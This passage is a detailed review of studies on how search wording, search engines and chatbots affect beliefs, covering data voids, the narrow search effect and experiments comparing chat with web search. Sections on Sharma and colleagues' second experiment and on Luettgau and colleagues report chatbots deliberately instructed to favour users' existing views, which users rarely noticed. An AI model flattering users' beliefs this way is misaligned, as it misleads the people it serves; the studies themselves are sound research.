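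The size of the effect on false stories is less certain than the five results suggest, because the fact-checkers often disagreed with one another. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles whose verdict would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of the four studies they retested.

### Copying the headline

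In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what Google returned. Of the people who searched about false articles, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% for true articles. Searching increased belief in false articles among people whose results included at least 10% unreliable links. Those who saw only very reliable sources were no more likely to believe the false articles than people who had not searched. This comparison does not prove that the links changed people's minds, because people's choice of query helped determine which links they saw.

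About 9% of queries consisted of the article's headline or web address. Of these, 77% returned at least one unreliable link in the top ten, compared with 21% of other queries. Some of those links led to the original article, but the difference was still large after excluding that article, at 57% and 18%. These figures imply that headline and address queries made up only about a quarter of the queries that returned an unreliable link.

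A short phrase from the headline can have a similar effect. One false article claimed that the US faced an "engineered famine" because of COVID lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Among participants' queries about the article, 63% of those with "engineered famine" returned an unreliable source, compared with none of those that used "famine" without "engineered". Participants chose their own search terms, so the queries may have differed in other words too. The contrast is still among the most direct evidence in these studies that a single loaded word can change the quality of the results.

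People with lower digital literacy were more likely to copy the article's headline or URL. People whose politics matched the article's slant were slightly more likely to see unreliable sources, but that difference could be due to chance. Even readers who doubt an article can end up with a slanted search query if they copy its words.

### Data voids

Aslett and colleagues explain their results partly through data voids, a term Golebiewski and boyd (2018) use in *Data Voids* for searches where relevant material is scarce, missing or deeply problematic. Pages that would rebut a false claim may not exist yet, or may use different words from the search. A void can therefore exist around a particular phrase even when there is plenty of good information on the subject. Reliable publications cover food shortages, for example, but seldom use the words "engineered famine".

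Breaking news can suddenly create a void. Few people had searched for Sutherland Springs, a small town in Texas, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit were linking the attacker to Antifa, a left-wing movement, and their posts influenced the first page of search results. *Newsweek* then ran a headline attributing the claim to far-right media. Search results cut the headline short, so readers saw the accusation but not who had made it.

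Other voids last longer. The man who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015 wrote that a search for "black on white crime" had led him to a white supremacist website. News coverage of the murders later added other kinds of pages to the results, but white nationalists moved on to a new phrase. Golebiewski and boyd argue that removing bad pages is not enough, because new ones can replace them unless good material exists for the same search. An AI assistant that searches with the user's phrase can also find little good material, which is one reason audits test chatbots with false narratives.

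Google sometimes warns users when its results look unreliable, but *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) reports that these banners appeared for only 0.02% of the queries in its sample. The number of results pages that qualified as data voids was up to 50 times the number that carried a low-quality warning, depending on how a data void was defined. The banners also appeared and disappeared inconsistently over short periods, so users could not assume that results without one were sound.

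## The narrow search experiments

The Swedish experiments left open whether a slanted search changes what a person thinks. Leung and Urminsky, two marketing researchers, tested this by measuring how beliefs affect queries and how the results affect beliefs. Leung told Dolan (2025), in *Scientists show how you're unknowingly sealing yourself in an information bubble*, that the idea came during a cold, when a search for "cold medicine side effects" returned much more alarming pages than one for "best medicine for cold symptoms". Most of the experiments use Google because the project began before AI search, and chatbots were added later. A chapter of Leung's doctoral dissertation, *How Technology Shapes Consumption* (2019), had already reported that search terms bias beliefs and that broader searches lead people to revise their beliefs more.

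Leung and Urminsky recruited 9,906 people for 21 studies and kept 8,877 after dropping those who failed attention checks, typed irrelevant queries or broke other rules. They preregistered 14 of the studies and report that their findings also hold when no one is excluded. They use "narrow search effect" to mean that leading queries change beliefs less than a broad search would.

### How beliefs affect the wording

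In Study 1a, 768 people rated their beliefs about six topics, such as the health effects of caffeine and the future of crime rates, and wrote search terms they would use to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated the direction of each term from 1 to 7, and Leung and Urminsky counted any term not rated at the midpoint as leading. Participants' terms included "caffeine negative effects" and "benefits of caffeine", according to Scientific American's *How You Search the Internet Can Reinforce Your Beliefs*.

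Even by this generous definition, the share of terms that were leading ranged from only 9% for crime to 34% for coronavirus, so most people typed something neutral on every topic. Tulane University's press release *The silent force behind online echo chambers?* therefore wrongly states that 90% of people unknowingly phrase queries to match their beliefs. The figure may be a garbled version of another finding, that at most about a tenth of participants said they were searching to confirm a belief.

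The direction of the terms correlated only weakly with people's beliefs, from 0.13 for caffeine and crime to 0.24 for coronavirus. The correlations are low partly because so many queries were neutral. If beliefs follow a bell curve, every leading term leans equally far, and people with strong beliefs are no more likely than others to use one, then the highest possible correlation is about 0.8 times the square root of the share of leading terms. For caffeine, where 25% were leading, the maximum would be 0.40, and a correlation of 0.13 would mean that about two-thirds of the leading terms matched the person's belief. The same rough calculation gives between three-quarters and six-sevenths for the other five topics. This fits Urminsky's comment to Chicago Booth Review that many people ask balanced questions, but those who don't tend to ask in a way that reflects their preconceptions.

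The link was stronger when people chose the subject. In Study 1b, 713 people each named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, and the correlation between belief and wording was 0.34. Of these people, 8% said they had chosen their term to confirm what they believed, and leaving them out lowered the correlation only to 0.31. In the three other studies for which Leung and Urminsky report such motives, the share was between 5% and 11%. People may not know their motives or want to admit them, so these figures don't rule out a wish to be proved right. But the figures fit Klayman and Ha's positive test strategy, which people can use without wanting to be proved right.

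The correlation also does not prove that belief caused the wording. A bad night's sleep after an espresso might lead someone both to believe caffeine is harmful and to search for "caffeine insomnia". That query would be sensible, but it would still return a one-sided set of pages.

Search data suggest that people also use leading queries outside the laboratory. Leung and Urminsky had independent coders rate the 73 caffeine-related terms that people type into Google at least 1,000 times a month. The coders rated 26% of them as leading, close to the 25% in Study 1a. Results for the most common terms were more slanted than results for a broad query, mainly towards caffeine's harms.

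The other data come from Google Trends, which reports the relative popularity of search terms. Between the US election of November 2020 and the inauguration in January 2021, the higher a state's Republican vote share, the more its residents searched for "Trump win" or "Trump won" compared with "Biden win" or "Biden won" (correlation 0.53). This figure is not comparable with those for individuals, because averaging over a whole state removes most of the personal variation. It also doesn't show what the searchers concluded, and a worried Biden voter could have searched for "Trump won" too.

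### What opposite searches do to beliefs

In Studies 2a to 2f, Leung and Urminsky tested whether the wording of a query affects the searcher's opinion. They randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite queries on a topic, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Participants then uploaded a screenshot and rated their opinion. Random assignment makes the two groups' earlier beliefs similar on average, so any later difference should come from the search.

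The effect sizes below are Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual ratings. For nuclear energy, *d* was 1.39, which means that a random person from the "good" group would rate it higher than a random person from the "bad" group about 84% of the time. For crime rates, *d* was 0.29, and the figure would be about 58%.

| Topic | Leading terms in Study 1a | Correlation of belief with wording | Gap in belief after opposite Google searches (*d*) |
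|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 |
| Caffeine | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 |
| Bitcoin | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Coronavirus | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 |

Most of these effects are much larger than you would expect from the correlations between belief and wording. Wording can change beliefs a great deal when an experimenter picks two opposite queries, but most people use neither query when they choose their own.

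The caffeine study also had a third group that searched for both benefits and risks. Its average belief was 4.43 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.06 for people who searched only for benefits and 3.51 for those who searched only for risks. Both narrow searches therefore shifted beliefs relative to the broad search, and the search for risks shifted them somewhat more.

Leung and Urminsky tested whether the wording of the query, rather than the search results, had changed people's beliefs. Typing "caffeine health risks" might make a person think about risks, or reveal what answer the experimenter expects. They gave 251 people one of the three caffeine queries and then showed everyone the same results, which came from the broad query. Beliefs did not differ between the groups. With about 84 people in each group, the test would very probably have detected a priming effect even half as large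 as the original caffeine effect. But it could have missed a small one, and it covered only caffeine, so it is weaker evidence against priming on a topic like crime, where the whole effect was small.

Urminsky told Chicago Booth Review that the same website sometimes published both a page on benefits and a page on risks, one for each kind of searcher. Audits that score whole websites miss differences between such pages.

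Study 2g used topics that mattered to the participants. The 674 people in the analysis named a food or drink they were unsure about and typed their own query into what they thought was a new search engine. The engine ignored the query and showed Google's top ten results for either the benefits or the risks of that item. People who saw results about benefits rated the item 4.30 on average, compared with 3.62 among those who saw results about risks.

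Leung and Urminsky report this as a *d* of 1.97, which is almost certainly a misprint. It would be by far the largest effect in the paper. For two groups of similar size, *d* is about 2*t*/√*df*, where *t* is the test statistic and *df* is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of participants. Their *t* of 4.51 with 672 degrees of freedom gives a *d* of 0.35. They probably printed the standard deviation instead of the effect size, since the averages and the *t* value imply a standard deviation of about 1.96. The same mistake would explain the 1.93 they report after excluding people who had searched to confirm a belief.

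The difference between the groups is still statistically significant, but the corrected effect is modest. Researchers use effect sizes to decide how many people a follow-up study needs, as Lakens (2013) explains in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*. A follow-up here would need about 130 people per group for the usual 80% chance of detecting the effect, but someone relying on the printed effect size would recruit about six.

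### The same queries in ChatGPT and Bing

In Study 3, Leung and Urminsky replaced Google's results with answers from ChatGPT 3.5. They prepared answers to eight leading queries, two for each of four topics, and showed each of 774 participants one answer. Participants did not chat with the model themselves. Because the model retrieved no documents, any slant came from how it responded to the prompt's wording, and the experiment does not test whether an assistant's retriever favours one side.

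With ChatGPT, beliefs again differed in the direction of the query. The effect was 0.53 for both gas prices and crime, and 0.50 for nuclear energy. This was about the same as Google's effect for gas prices, larger for crime and much smaller for nuclear energy, although different people took part in the two sets of studies.

For caffeine, Leung and Urminsky report a *d* of 0.1 and a *p*-value below 0.001, which cannot both be right. With about 97 people per answer, a *d* of 0.1 would give a *t* of about 0.7, which could easily occur by chance. A *p*-value below 0.001 would require a *d* of roughly 0.5 or more, about the same as for the other topics. The printed *d* is probably missing a digit, but the main text does not include the averages needed to calculate the exact value.

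Each answer also acknowledged the other side. The one on the benefits of caffeine ended by warning that too much can cause insomnia and a fast heartbeat. Urminsky told Chicago Booth Review that a typical answer gave about three paragraphs of detail on what the user asked and then a caveat, and that the caveat "is not enough". The two groups still disagreed after reading the answers, but every answer had a caveat, so the experiment cannot show whether the caveats reduced the effect.

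The results also depend on eight particular texts from a model that is now several generations old. People write differently to a chatbot than to a search engine. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) found that ChatGPT users began with a narrow query far more often than Google users, though "narrow" there means specific, not slanted. Because Leung and Urminsky chose the queries and measured beliefs only afterwards, Study 3 does not support Tulane University's statement that tools like ChatGPT "can deepen polarization".

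Bing, which used GPT-4 and summarised a range of web sources, came closer to an assistant that searches before it answers. It broadened the query about nuclear energy and also changed "gas prices will go up" to "gas prices prediction". But it did not broaden every query, and Leung and Urminsky found the narrow search effect again when they tested caffeine queries on 296 people.

Urminsky also said in the interview with Chicago Booth Review that the effect disappeared on topics where Bing had rewritten the query into a balanced one. If so, rewriting the query before retrieval can be enough to remove the slant that the user's wording would have introduced. But the only Bing experiment described in the published paper is about caffeine, so this is weaker evidence than the other results.

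### From a person's own query to a changed belief

Study 4 tested the separate links together. Leung and Urminsky asked 751 people for their beliefs about caffeine and for a search term of their own. A randomly chosen half then searched Google with their own term, while the other half had to use "caffeine health benefits and risks". Everyone then rated their beliefs again. Other people rated the direction of the participants' terms, which had a correlation of 0.22 with prior beliefs.

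The main result is a slope measuring how much of the gap between two people's beliefs remains after they search. The gap shrinks if the slope is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Leung and Urminsky report slopes of 0.64 for people's own queries and 0.55 for the broad query. The degrees of freedom suggest that the first slope leaves out the part of the effect that came through the wording of the query, which they estimate at 0.045. Adding it back gives about 0.69, which exceeds 0.55 by the 0.14 they report as the effect of the broad query.

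Two people who started four points apart would therefore end about 2.7 points apart after using their own queries, and about 2.2 points apart after using the broad one. On average, people's own searches preserved more of their differences than a broad search did, but did not amplify them. Some of the shrinkage is probably not real, because people's ratings of the same belief vary from one time to the next, and this noise pulls the slope below 1. The noise affects both groups equally, so it does not explain the difference between them. Because the slope is an average, a minority could still have become more extreme.

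The size of the benefit is uncertain. The data are compatible with anything from almost no benefit to about twice the estimate (*p* = 0.029 for the difference between the slopes).

The measured direction of the wording accounts for only 0.045 of the 0.69 connection between people's beliefs before and after, or about 7%. Most of the connection came from something else, such as what people already knew or how they read the results. The 0.045 is also only about a third of the 0.14 gained from the broad query. The raters may have missed subtler slants in the wording, or asking explicitly for benefits and risks may return fuller coverage of both than a neutral query does. In the second case, broadening would help even people whose own wording did not lean either way.

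Study 5 tested whether a search can also affect what people do. In a laboratory, 346 students in the Netherlands searched Google for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, summarised what they found, and chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who had searched for benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated drink over the decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had searched for risks. No group used a broad query, so the 16-point difference could be due to reading about benefits encouraging students to choose caffeine, reading about risks discouraging them, or both. The students also chose right after reading, when the effect was probably strongest.

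### What users can do for themselves

Study 6 tested whether people would correct for one-sided results by using different words in a second search. In the study, 130 people searched for caffeine's health effects in their own words, and half then got a prompt to search again. The correlation between first and final beliefs was 0.58 after one search and 0.73 after two, so the second search did not weaken the link between people's earlier and final views. Dolan reports that people used similar terms the second time and got similarly one-sided results.

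The difference between 0.58 and 0.73 could easily be due to chance. The reported *p*-value of 0.08 comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in one direction, and the usual two-tailed test would double it. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from searching again. It also tested only a general prompt, so it doesn't show what would happen if people searched for the opposite of their original query.

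In Study 7, 431 people searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. A prompt invited them to consider how their beliefs might have differed if they had used the opposite query. The two groups' belief ratings were 1.67 points apart when the prompt came only after the ratings, and 0.87 points apart when it came before the search.

Halving the gap with a single question is a substantial result, though Scientific American describes the effect as small and Urminsky told Chicago Booth Review that making people aware of the problem "didn't seem to work very well". Leung and Urminsky describe the prompt better in the paper, as "impactful but ultimately insufficient". Getting people to ask the question outside an experiment is the harder problem. The prompt also told participants which query was the opposite one, and it may have hinted at what the researchers were testing. Neither Study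 6 nor Study 7 had a preregistered plan.

### Broader results and broader answers

The last four experiments changed the system rather than the user. In Study 8a, 333 people typed their own queries about caffeine into a search engine built for the experiment. The engine showed each person results for their own query, for caffeine's benefits, for its risks, or for both benefits and risks. People who saw results about benefits had the most favourable beliefs about caffeine, followed by those who saw results about both. People who saw results for risks or for their own query had the least favourable beliefs. The results for participants' own queries therefore affected them much like results about risks, which is consistent with the negative lean in the results for popular caffeine searches.

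The other three experiments compared an ordinary response with a broader one. Study 8b was about how age affects thinking abilities. This topic was in the news because of criticism of President Biden's age, though the instructions did not mention him. The broad results combined pages on how thinking improves with age and pages on how it declines. In Study 9a, five of the ten results came from the user's own query and five from a broad query.

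| Study | Topic | Participants analysed | Average belief, ordinary response | Average belief, broader response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8b, search results | Age and thinking | 770 | 3.28 | 3.88 |
| 9a, mixed search results | Caffeine | 193 | 4.22 | 4.72 |
| 9b, chatbot answers | Age and thinking | 793 | 3.40 | 3.98 |

Higher numbers mean a more positive view of caffeine, or of how thinking changes with age. All three differences were statistically significant, though Study 9a's was only barely so (*p* = 0.036). That study also lost its preregistered status, because the connection to Google failed partway through and Leung and Urminsky could not recruit as many people as they had planned.

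Study 9b comes closest to testing how to design an AI assistant. Each participant wrote a question, and ChatGPT answered it in about 250 words under one of two hidden instructions. One asked for the most relevant and accurate answer, in bullet points, and the other asked for a balanced view with pros and cons, several perspectives and additional details. The two groups differed by 0.58 points (*d* of about 0.39), so a few words in a hidden prompt can change what users believe, even when the model is the same and users write their own questions. As in Study 3, Leung and Urminsky describe no document retrieval, so the result concerns how the model writes an answer, not how it selects evidence.

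Leung and Urminsky describe these results as greater belief updating, but the experiments mostly show that the average rating moved. If a broader search takes Ruth from 7 to 8 on nuclear energy and Karl from 3 to 4, the average rises by a point, but they are still four points apart. Studies 8 and 9 compared only ratings made after the search, so unlike Study 4, they cannot show whether people with opposite views moved closer together. They do show that the breadth of the response affects beliefs, and the rise in the averages suggests that the ordinary responses leaned negative.

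The experiments also do not show whether the broader responses made anyone's beliefs more accurate. Unlike the studies of medical treatments, they did not score beliefs against the evidence. If thinking abilities mostly decline with age, an answer that gives equal space to improvement could look fairer but make people's beliefs less accurate.

Participants rated the broader responses about as useful and relevant as the ordinary ones in all four experiments. Leung told Dolan that this was the most surprising finding, because technology companies tend to assume that users want narrow answers. This result removes one objection to broadening, at least for questions like these. But each person saw only one version, so nobody could compare the two. In Study 2g, the engine ignored people's queries and randomly showed them results about either benefits or risks, and people gave both similar ratings.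 Such ratings may not be sensitive enough to detect a loss of quality.

Leung and Urminsky also suggest a "Search Broadly" button, the opposite of Google's "I'm Feeling Lucky", which goes straight to the first result. In a survey of 101 people, 84% were interested in using one. Expressing interest in a survey takes little effort, and Urminsky conceded to Chicago Booth Review that people might not press the button often. He thought it would still remind them that no single set of results is the true one.

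### Topics on which people resist changing their minds

Nine of the 21 studies concern only caffeine. Leung and Urminsky chose it because people have opinions about it that they are willing to change, there is a reasonable case on each side, and search engines are unlikely to adjust their results for it as they might for a political controversy. These are good reasons to use caffeine to test a mechanism, but they also make the mechanism easier to detect.

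The effect occurs only when people's beliefs influence their wording, the system responds differently to opposite wordings, and readers are willing to be persuaded. Leung and Urminsky expect it to be weaker when a news event leads everyone to type the same phrase, or when a search engine already returns balanced results whatever the query. Broadening may also have less effect on people with strong political views, and on some subjects it could bring in misinformation.

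Leung told Dolan that the researchers hope to apply their findings to highly polarised topics next. Their only evidence from politics is the Google Trends data, which do not measure beliefs. None of the 21 studies used a politically divisive question to repeat Study 4's comparison of beliefs before and after a search.

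## Conversational search compared with web search

What people type to a chatbot could differ from what they type into a search engine, because a full sentence has more room for an opinion than a few keywords. Leung and Urminsky did not compare the two, but *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) did in the first of its two experiments. Chatbot users asked more questions that favoured their own side, but their opinions moved no further than those of people using web search.

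### One collection of documents, three ways to search it

Sharma and colleagues recruited 115 people in the US and gave each of them one of three questions: whether the government should provide universal health care, whether it should fund sanctuary cities (which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement), or whether student loan debt should be eliminated. Participants rated their attitude on a six-point scale with no midpoint, so everyone had to take a side. They then made at least three searches, wrote an essay of 50 to 100 words and rated their attitude again. Finally, they read two new articles, one from each side, and rated how much they agreed with each, how much they trusted it and how extreme it seemed.

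All three systems searched the same 47 documents on a topic, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and 9 were neutral. Forty people used an ordinary search page, which listed each document's title and first 200 characters. Another 38 used a RAG chatbot, which sent the retrieved text and the conversation so far to GPT-4 with instructions to stay neutral. The other 37 used the same chatbot with linked references in its answers. The collection was nearly balanced, so any slant would have to come mostly from what people asked and what they chose to read.

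### How far the queries leaned

Sharma and colleagues calculated each person's confirmatory querying as follows:

(queries favouring the person's view − queries opposing it) ÷ all the person's queries

Someone who supports funding sanctuary cities and asks twice about the benefits, once about the costs and once about the history would score (2 − 1)/4, or 25%. Someone who asks only neutral questions, or asks equally about both sides, scores zero. Two researchers coded a fifth of the 391 queries without being told which system each came from, and agreed closely. One of them then coded the rest. The coders may sometimes have guessed the system, since people write to chatbots in a recognisable way.

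| Measure | Web search | Chatbot | Chatbot with references | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory querying | 1.46% | 15.00% | 16.15% | 0.01 |
| Attitude change towards own side (six-point scale) | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.60 |
| Essay sentences for own side minus those against | 35.39% | 34.77% | 34.83% | 0.998 |
| Agreement with own side's article minus the other's | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 | 0.002 |
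| Trust in own side's article minus the other's | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Extremeness of own side's article minus the other's | −0.53 | −1.11 | −1.08 | 0.21 |

The 40 web searchers together typed about two more queries for their own side than against it. Each chatbot group typed about 20 more, out of roughly 130 queries. The relative difference is large, but it amounts to about one extra confirming query for every two chatbot users.

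Most chatbot queries were probably neutral. Sharma and colleagues report that 20.16% of queries favoured the participant's own view and 5.16% opposed it, apparently as averages for everyone in the study. These figures may instead describe only the chatbot group without references, because the difference between them is exactly the 15.00% reported for that group, whereas the average across all 115 people would be about 10.7%. If so, about three-quarters of that group's queries took no side, which fits Leung and Urminsky's finding that most people's search terms are neutral.

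The paper tests six hypotheses, which increases the risk that at least one result is due to chance. With a strict correction for multiple tests, the difference in agreement would remain significant, but the difference in querying would narrowly miss significance.

### Attitudes and essays

On average, attitudes barely changed in any group, so by this measure all three systems preserved their users' views and none amplified them. Some people may still have shifted in opposite directions, because those changes could cancel out in the averages.

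The essays were also equally one-sided in all three groups, with far more sentences for the writer's own side than against it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the neutral systems gave people fairly balanced information despite their leading queries. If so, the slant introduced by the wording could have been removed during retrieval, which drew on documents from both sides, or during writing, where GPT-4 was instructed to be neutral. It's hard to tell which, because the paper does not report the mix of stances in the documents retrieved for each query. Leung and Urminsky's chatbot experiment shows that the writing step could have a substantial effect, since a hidden instruction to give broad answers changed people's beliefs.

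The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. When the two chatbot groups are pooled, the data are compatible with chat moving people about a quarter of a point further towards their own side than web search did, and with an extra lean of about 16 percentage points in the essays.

### Reactions to new articles

The groups did differ in how they rated the two new articles. Everyone tended to prefer the article from their own side, but the gap in agreement was 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale among chatbot users, compared with 0.8 among web searchers. The gap in trust was also larger with the chatbots, although only the version with references differed reliably from web search. The difference in perceived extremeness could easily be due to chance.

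Sharma and colleagues interpret these ratings as a form of polarisation caused by biased querying, but they do not test whether the people who wrote the most one-sided queries also gave the most one-sided ratings. No group rated the articles without searching first, so chat may have widened the gap or web search may have narrowed it. The second explanation is plausible because web searchers had just opened an average of 3.28 articles from the other side and may have become used to reading such arguments at length. Chatbot users had read mostly short summaries. In that case, chat would have failed to moderate people's reactions rather than made them more extreme.

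### Whether chat made people more biased

Sharma and colleagues suggest that people express more of their opinions to a chatbot than to a search engine because a chatbot feels more like a conversation partner. For example, one participant complained to the chatbot that American colleges were greedy and overpriced and asked whether that was the real issue instead of loan forgiveness, which few people would type into a search box.

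People can be equally biased in search and chat but show it more in chat. A supporter and an opponent of loan forgiveness might both type "student loan forgiveness" into a search engine, and both would score zero. If they wrote full sentences to a chatbot, their views might become visible. The experiment therefore supports the claim that chat produces more leading queries better than it supports the claim that chat makes people more biased. The wording matters for a RAG assistant either way, because its retriever receives only the words.

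The two kinds of system also used different search methods. The web page used Double Metaphone, which matches words by sound and so tolerates misspellings, while the chatbots used semantic search, which compares meanings. Sharma and colleagues say that the chatbots' answers drew on the same articles that web search would have returned for the same query, but two such different methods would often choose different articles. The search method could also explain some of the difference in wording, because someone who typed a long question into the web page and got poor results might have switched to keywords. Comparing only first queries, which the results could not have affected, would help to separate this explanation from others, but the paper reports only the totals.

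People also made few searches, averaging 3.15 with web search and just over 3.5 with the chatbots, when the minimum was three. The score of a person who typed three queries could vary only in steps of 33 percentage points, and they may have typed some of those queries only to meet the minimum.

Finally, web searchers still had to choose which articles to open, and the measure leaves this out. On average, they opened 4.48 articles that agreed with them and 3.28 that disagreed, so 58% of their clicks on articles that took a side went to ones that agreed with them. Chatbot users spent about 117 seconds reading answers that agreed with them and 79 seconds reading answers that disagreed, so 60% of that time went to answers that agreed. Clicks and seconds are not directly comparable, and the reading times partly reflect how many answers of each kind people received. Still, the similar shares suggest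 that chat may have moved some of the selection from clicking on results to wording queries, without increasing it much overall.

Other studies find that chat changes how people search, though none coded whether queries favoured the user's opinion. In *Learning by Chatting?*, ChatGPT users began with narrower queries partly because they tailored them to their own circumstances instead of asking for an overview. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) found a similar problem when people looked for live events. Their results were limited to what they already had in mind, because a blank chat box doesn't show the available options as a menu of filters does.

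These habits may change with experience. According to *Trapped by Expectations* (2025), people's earlier use of search engines, voice assistants and chatbots affects how they word their prompts. Sharma and colleagues used a GPT-4 model from June 2023, when most people had used AI chatbots for a few months at most.

### References that few people open

Adding references made almost no difference to confirmatory querying, but participants who could open them clicked on an average of only 0.43 per session. The experiment therefore tested the effect of displaying sources and provides little evidence about the effect of reading them.

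He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, used a similar essay task to test source displays that were harder to ignore. They randomly assigned 394 people to a chatbot with no visible sources or to one of four designs that showed them: an expandable list, cards that appeared when users hovered over a citation, a list below the answer, or a sidebar aligned with the text. The chatbot used a Perplexity model that searched the live web, which is more realistic than searching a collection of 47 documents.

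People who saw sources in a list below the answer or in a sidebar moved the mouse over them about 25 times on average, compared with about four or five times for the other two designs. But people averaged less than one click in every design. The number and length of prompts were similar with and without sources. He and Liu left analysis of the prompts' content to future work, so their study does not show whether references affect the slant of queries.

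The sidebar increased people's agreement with the claim they were researching, possibly because visible sources make an answer more persuasive whether or not anyone reads them. The estimate is hard to interpret, however, because the statistical model also lets the sidebar's effect vary with the number of citations. Unless He and Liu centred the citation counts, which they do not mention doing, the reported effect is for a sidebar with no citations. The estimate also measures movement towards the claim, which would make a supporter more extreme and an opponent less so.

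*The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbot users visited fewer outside websites than Google users but did just as well at choosing the best of several options. Because such a task has a best answer, people can do well without seeing the alternatives in detail. Skipping the sources is riskier when the chatbot's answer is wrong, and *The Chat Chamber Effect* reports that ChatGPT users did not check false statements that fit their existing beliefs.

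### A chatbot that takes sides

In their second experiment, Sharma and colleagues biased the chatbot towards some participants' own side and towards the opposite side for others. The biased versions retrieved only neutral documents and documents from the favoured side, and the researchers instructed GPT-4 to favour that side too. In early trials, a very strong bias made the chatbot ignore people's questions and users soon lost interest, so the researchers reduced it.

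The analysis covers 223 people, 148 of them new. The other 75 were the two chatbot groups from the first experiment, reused as the neutral condition.

| Measure | Chatbot on the user's side | Neutral chatbot | Chatbot on the opposite side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory querying | 42.92% | 15.57% | 12.33% |
| Attitude change towards own side | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Essay sentences for own side minus those against | 51.69% | 34.79% | 15.58% |
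| Agreement with own side's article minus the other's | 2.44 | 1.84 | 1.51 |

With the agreeing chatbot, people's queries leaned towards their own side nearly three times as much as with the neutral one, a difference of about one confirming query per person. This increase must have come after the first query, because nobody had seen a biased answer before then. Later queries may have leaned more because people felt encouraged to express their opinions, or because they followed up on what the chatbot had told them. One user replied "Yeah, give me that information please" and asked for the arguments in favour of sanctuary cities, which reads like accepting an offer. Either way, a slant in one answer can affect the next search, and a test with a single question would not detect this.

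People did not reliably notice when the chatbot was biased toward their views. On a scale where 3 meant unbiased, they rated the agreeing chatbot 3.28 and the neutral one 3.05, a difference that could be due to chance. They did notice when it was biased against their views, rating it 2.64. Users may therefore complain more often about an assistant that challenges their views than about an equally biased one that agrees with them.

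The neutral group came from the first experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to a neutral or a biased chatbot. The group's 15.57% is the average of the two earlier chatbot groups, so it does not replicate the first result. The comparison between the two biased chatbots avoids this problem, and it showed clear differences in querying, essays and agreement.

The evidence on attitude change is less clear. The average change was 0.27 with the agreeing chatbot, which differed only marginally from the zero change with the neutral chatbot (*p* = 0.053) and not reliably from the 0.08 with the opposing chatbot. However, the 0.27 does differ from zero when people are compared with their own earlier ratings. With 73 people and a standard deviation of 0.75, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.44. This is a small amplification effect from a chatbot that had both one-sided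 documents and instructions to take the user's side. An effect of this size would probably not have been detected in the first experiment.

The opposing chatbot did little to change people's minds or their queries, although their essays became more balanced. Sharma and colleagues conclude that arguing the other side is not enough, and suggest gentler methods such as having the chatbot propose more varied queries. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found a stronger effect among 83 people. 59% of those who talked to a chatbot that always disagreed with them changed their opinion, compared with 31% for a balanced chatbot and 33% for one that agreed. These chatbots were discussion partners, and someone debating may have to respond to an opposing argument that someone gathering material for an essay can leave out.

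### Later comparisons of chat and search

Later studies compared chat with web search in larger samples or more realistic settings. None of those described here repeated the coding of queries, so the finding about confirmatory querying still comes from one experiment with 115 people. The later studies are more informative about attitudes, and their results on attitudes are mostly consistent with the null results.

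*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 1,147 people in the UK. Its lead authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Participants researched two of four political topics, such as immigration and climate change, with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine. Research increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones by nearly the same amount in both groups. Political opinions also shifted slightly towards progressive views, to a similar degree in both groups. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search engine users.

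Luettgau and colleagues go slightly beyond their data in treating the two methods as equally effective. They decided in advance that a difference within 0.05 of zero would be negligible. They estimated a difference of 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. To establish equivalence, that whole range would have to lie within 0.05 of zero, but it extends well beyond that. A difference of 0.13 would be half as large as the effect of doing the research at all, which was 0.26.

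They also found no difference in "extremism", but they defined this as crossing from one side of an issue to the other, so the measure does not capture amplification, such as a move from mild to strong support. They put the dividing line at 3.5, although the midpoint of a 1-to-7 scale is 4.

In a study of 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to support whatever the user already believed. This version changed belief in true and false statements no more than the standard chatbot did, which seems to contradict Sharma and colleagues' second experiment. But the main analysis averages over people who started with different beliefs. If a flattering chatbot makes one person more favourable to nuclear energy and another less favourable, the two changes largely cancel out. Sharma and colleagues avoided this by measuring how far each person moved towards their own side. Luettgau and colleagues'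 chatbots also had no web search, so the study does not test what happens when the retrieved documents also favour the user's view.

Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, did record whether people's attitudes became stronger. They assigned 194 people to use either live web search or a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini to research one of four debates, such as whether schools should require uniforms. Their preregistered study is the closest of the later ones to Sharma and colleagues' first experiment.

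| Attitude after the task | Chatbot | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Strengthened | 16.3% | 17.7% |
| Weakened | 12.2% | 11.5% |
| Moved to the other side | 5.1% | 3.1% |

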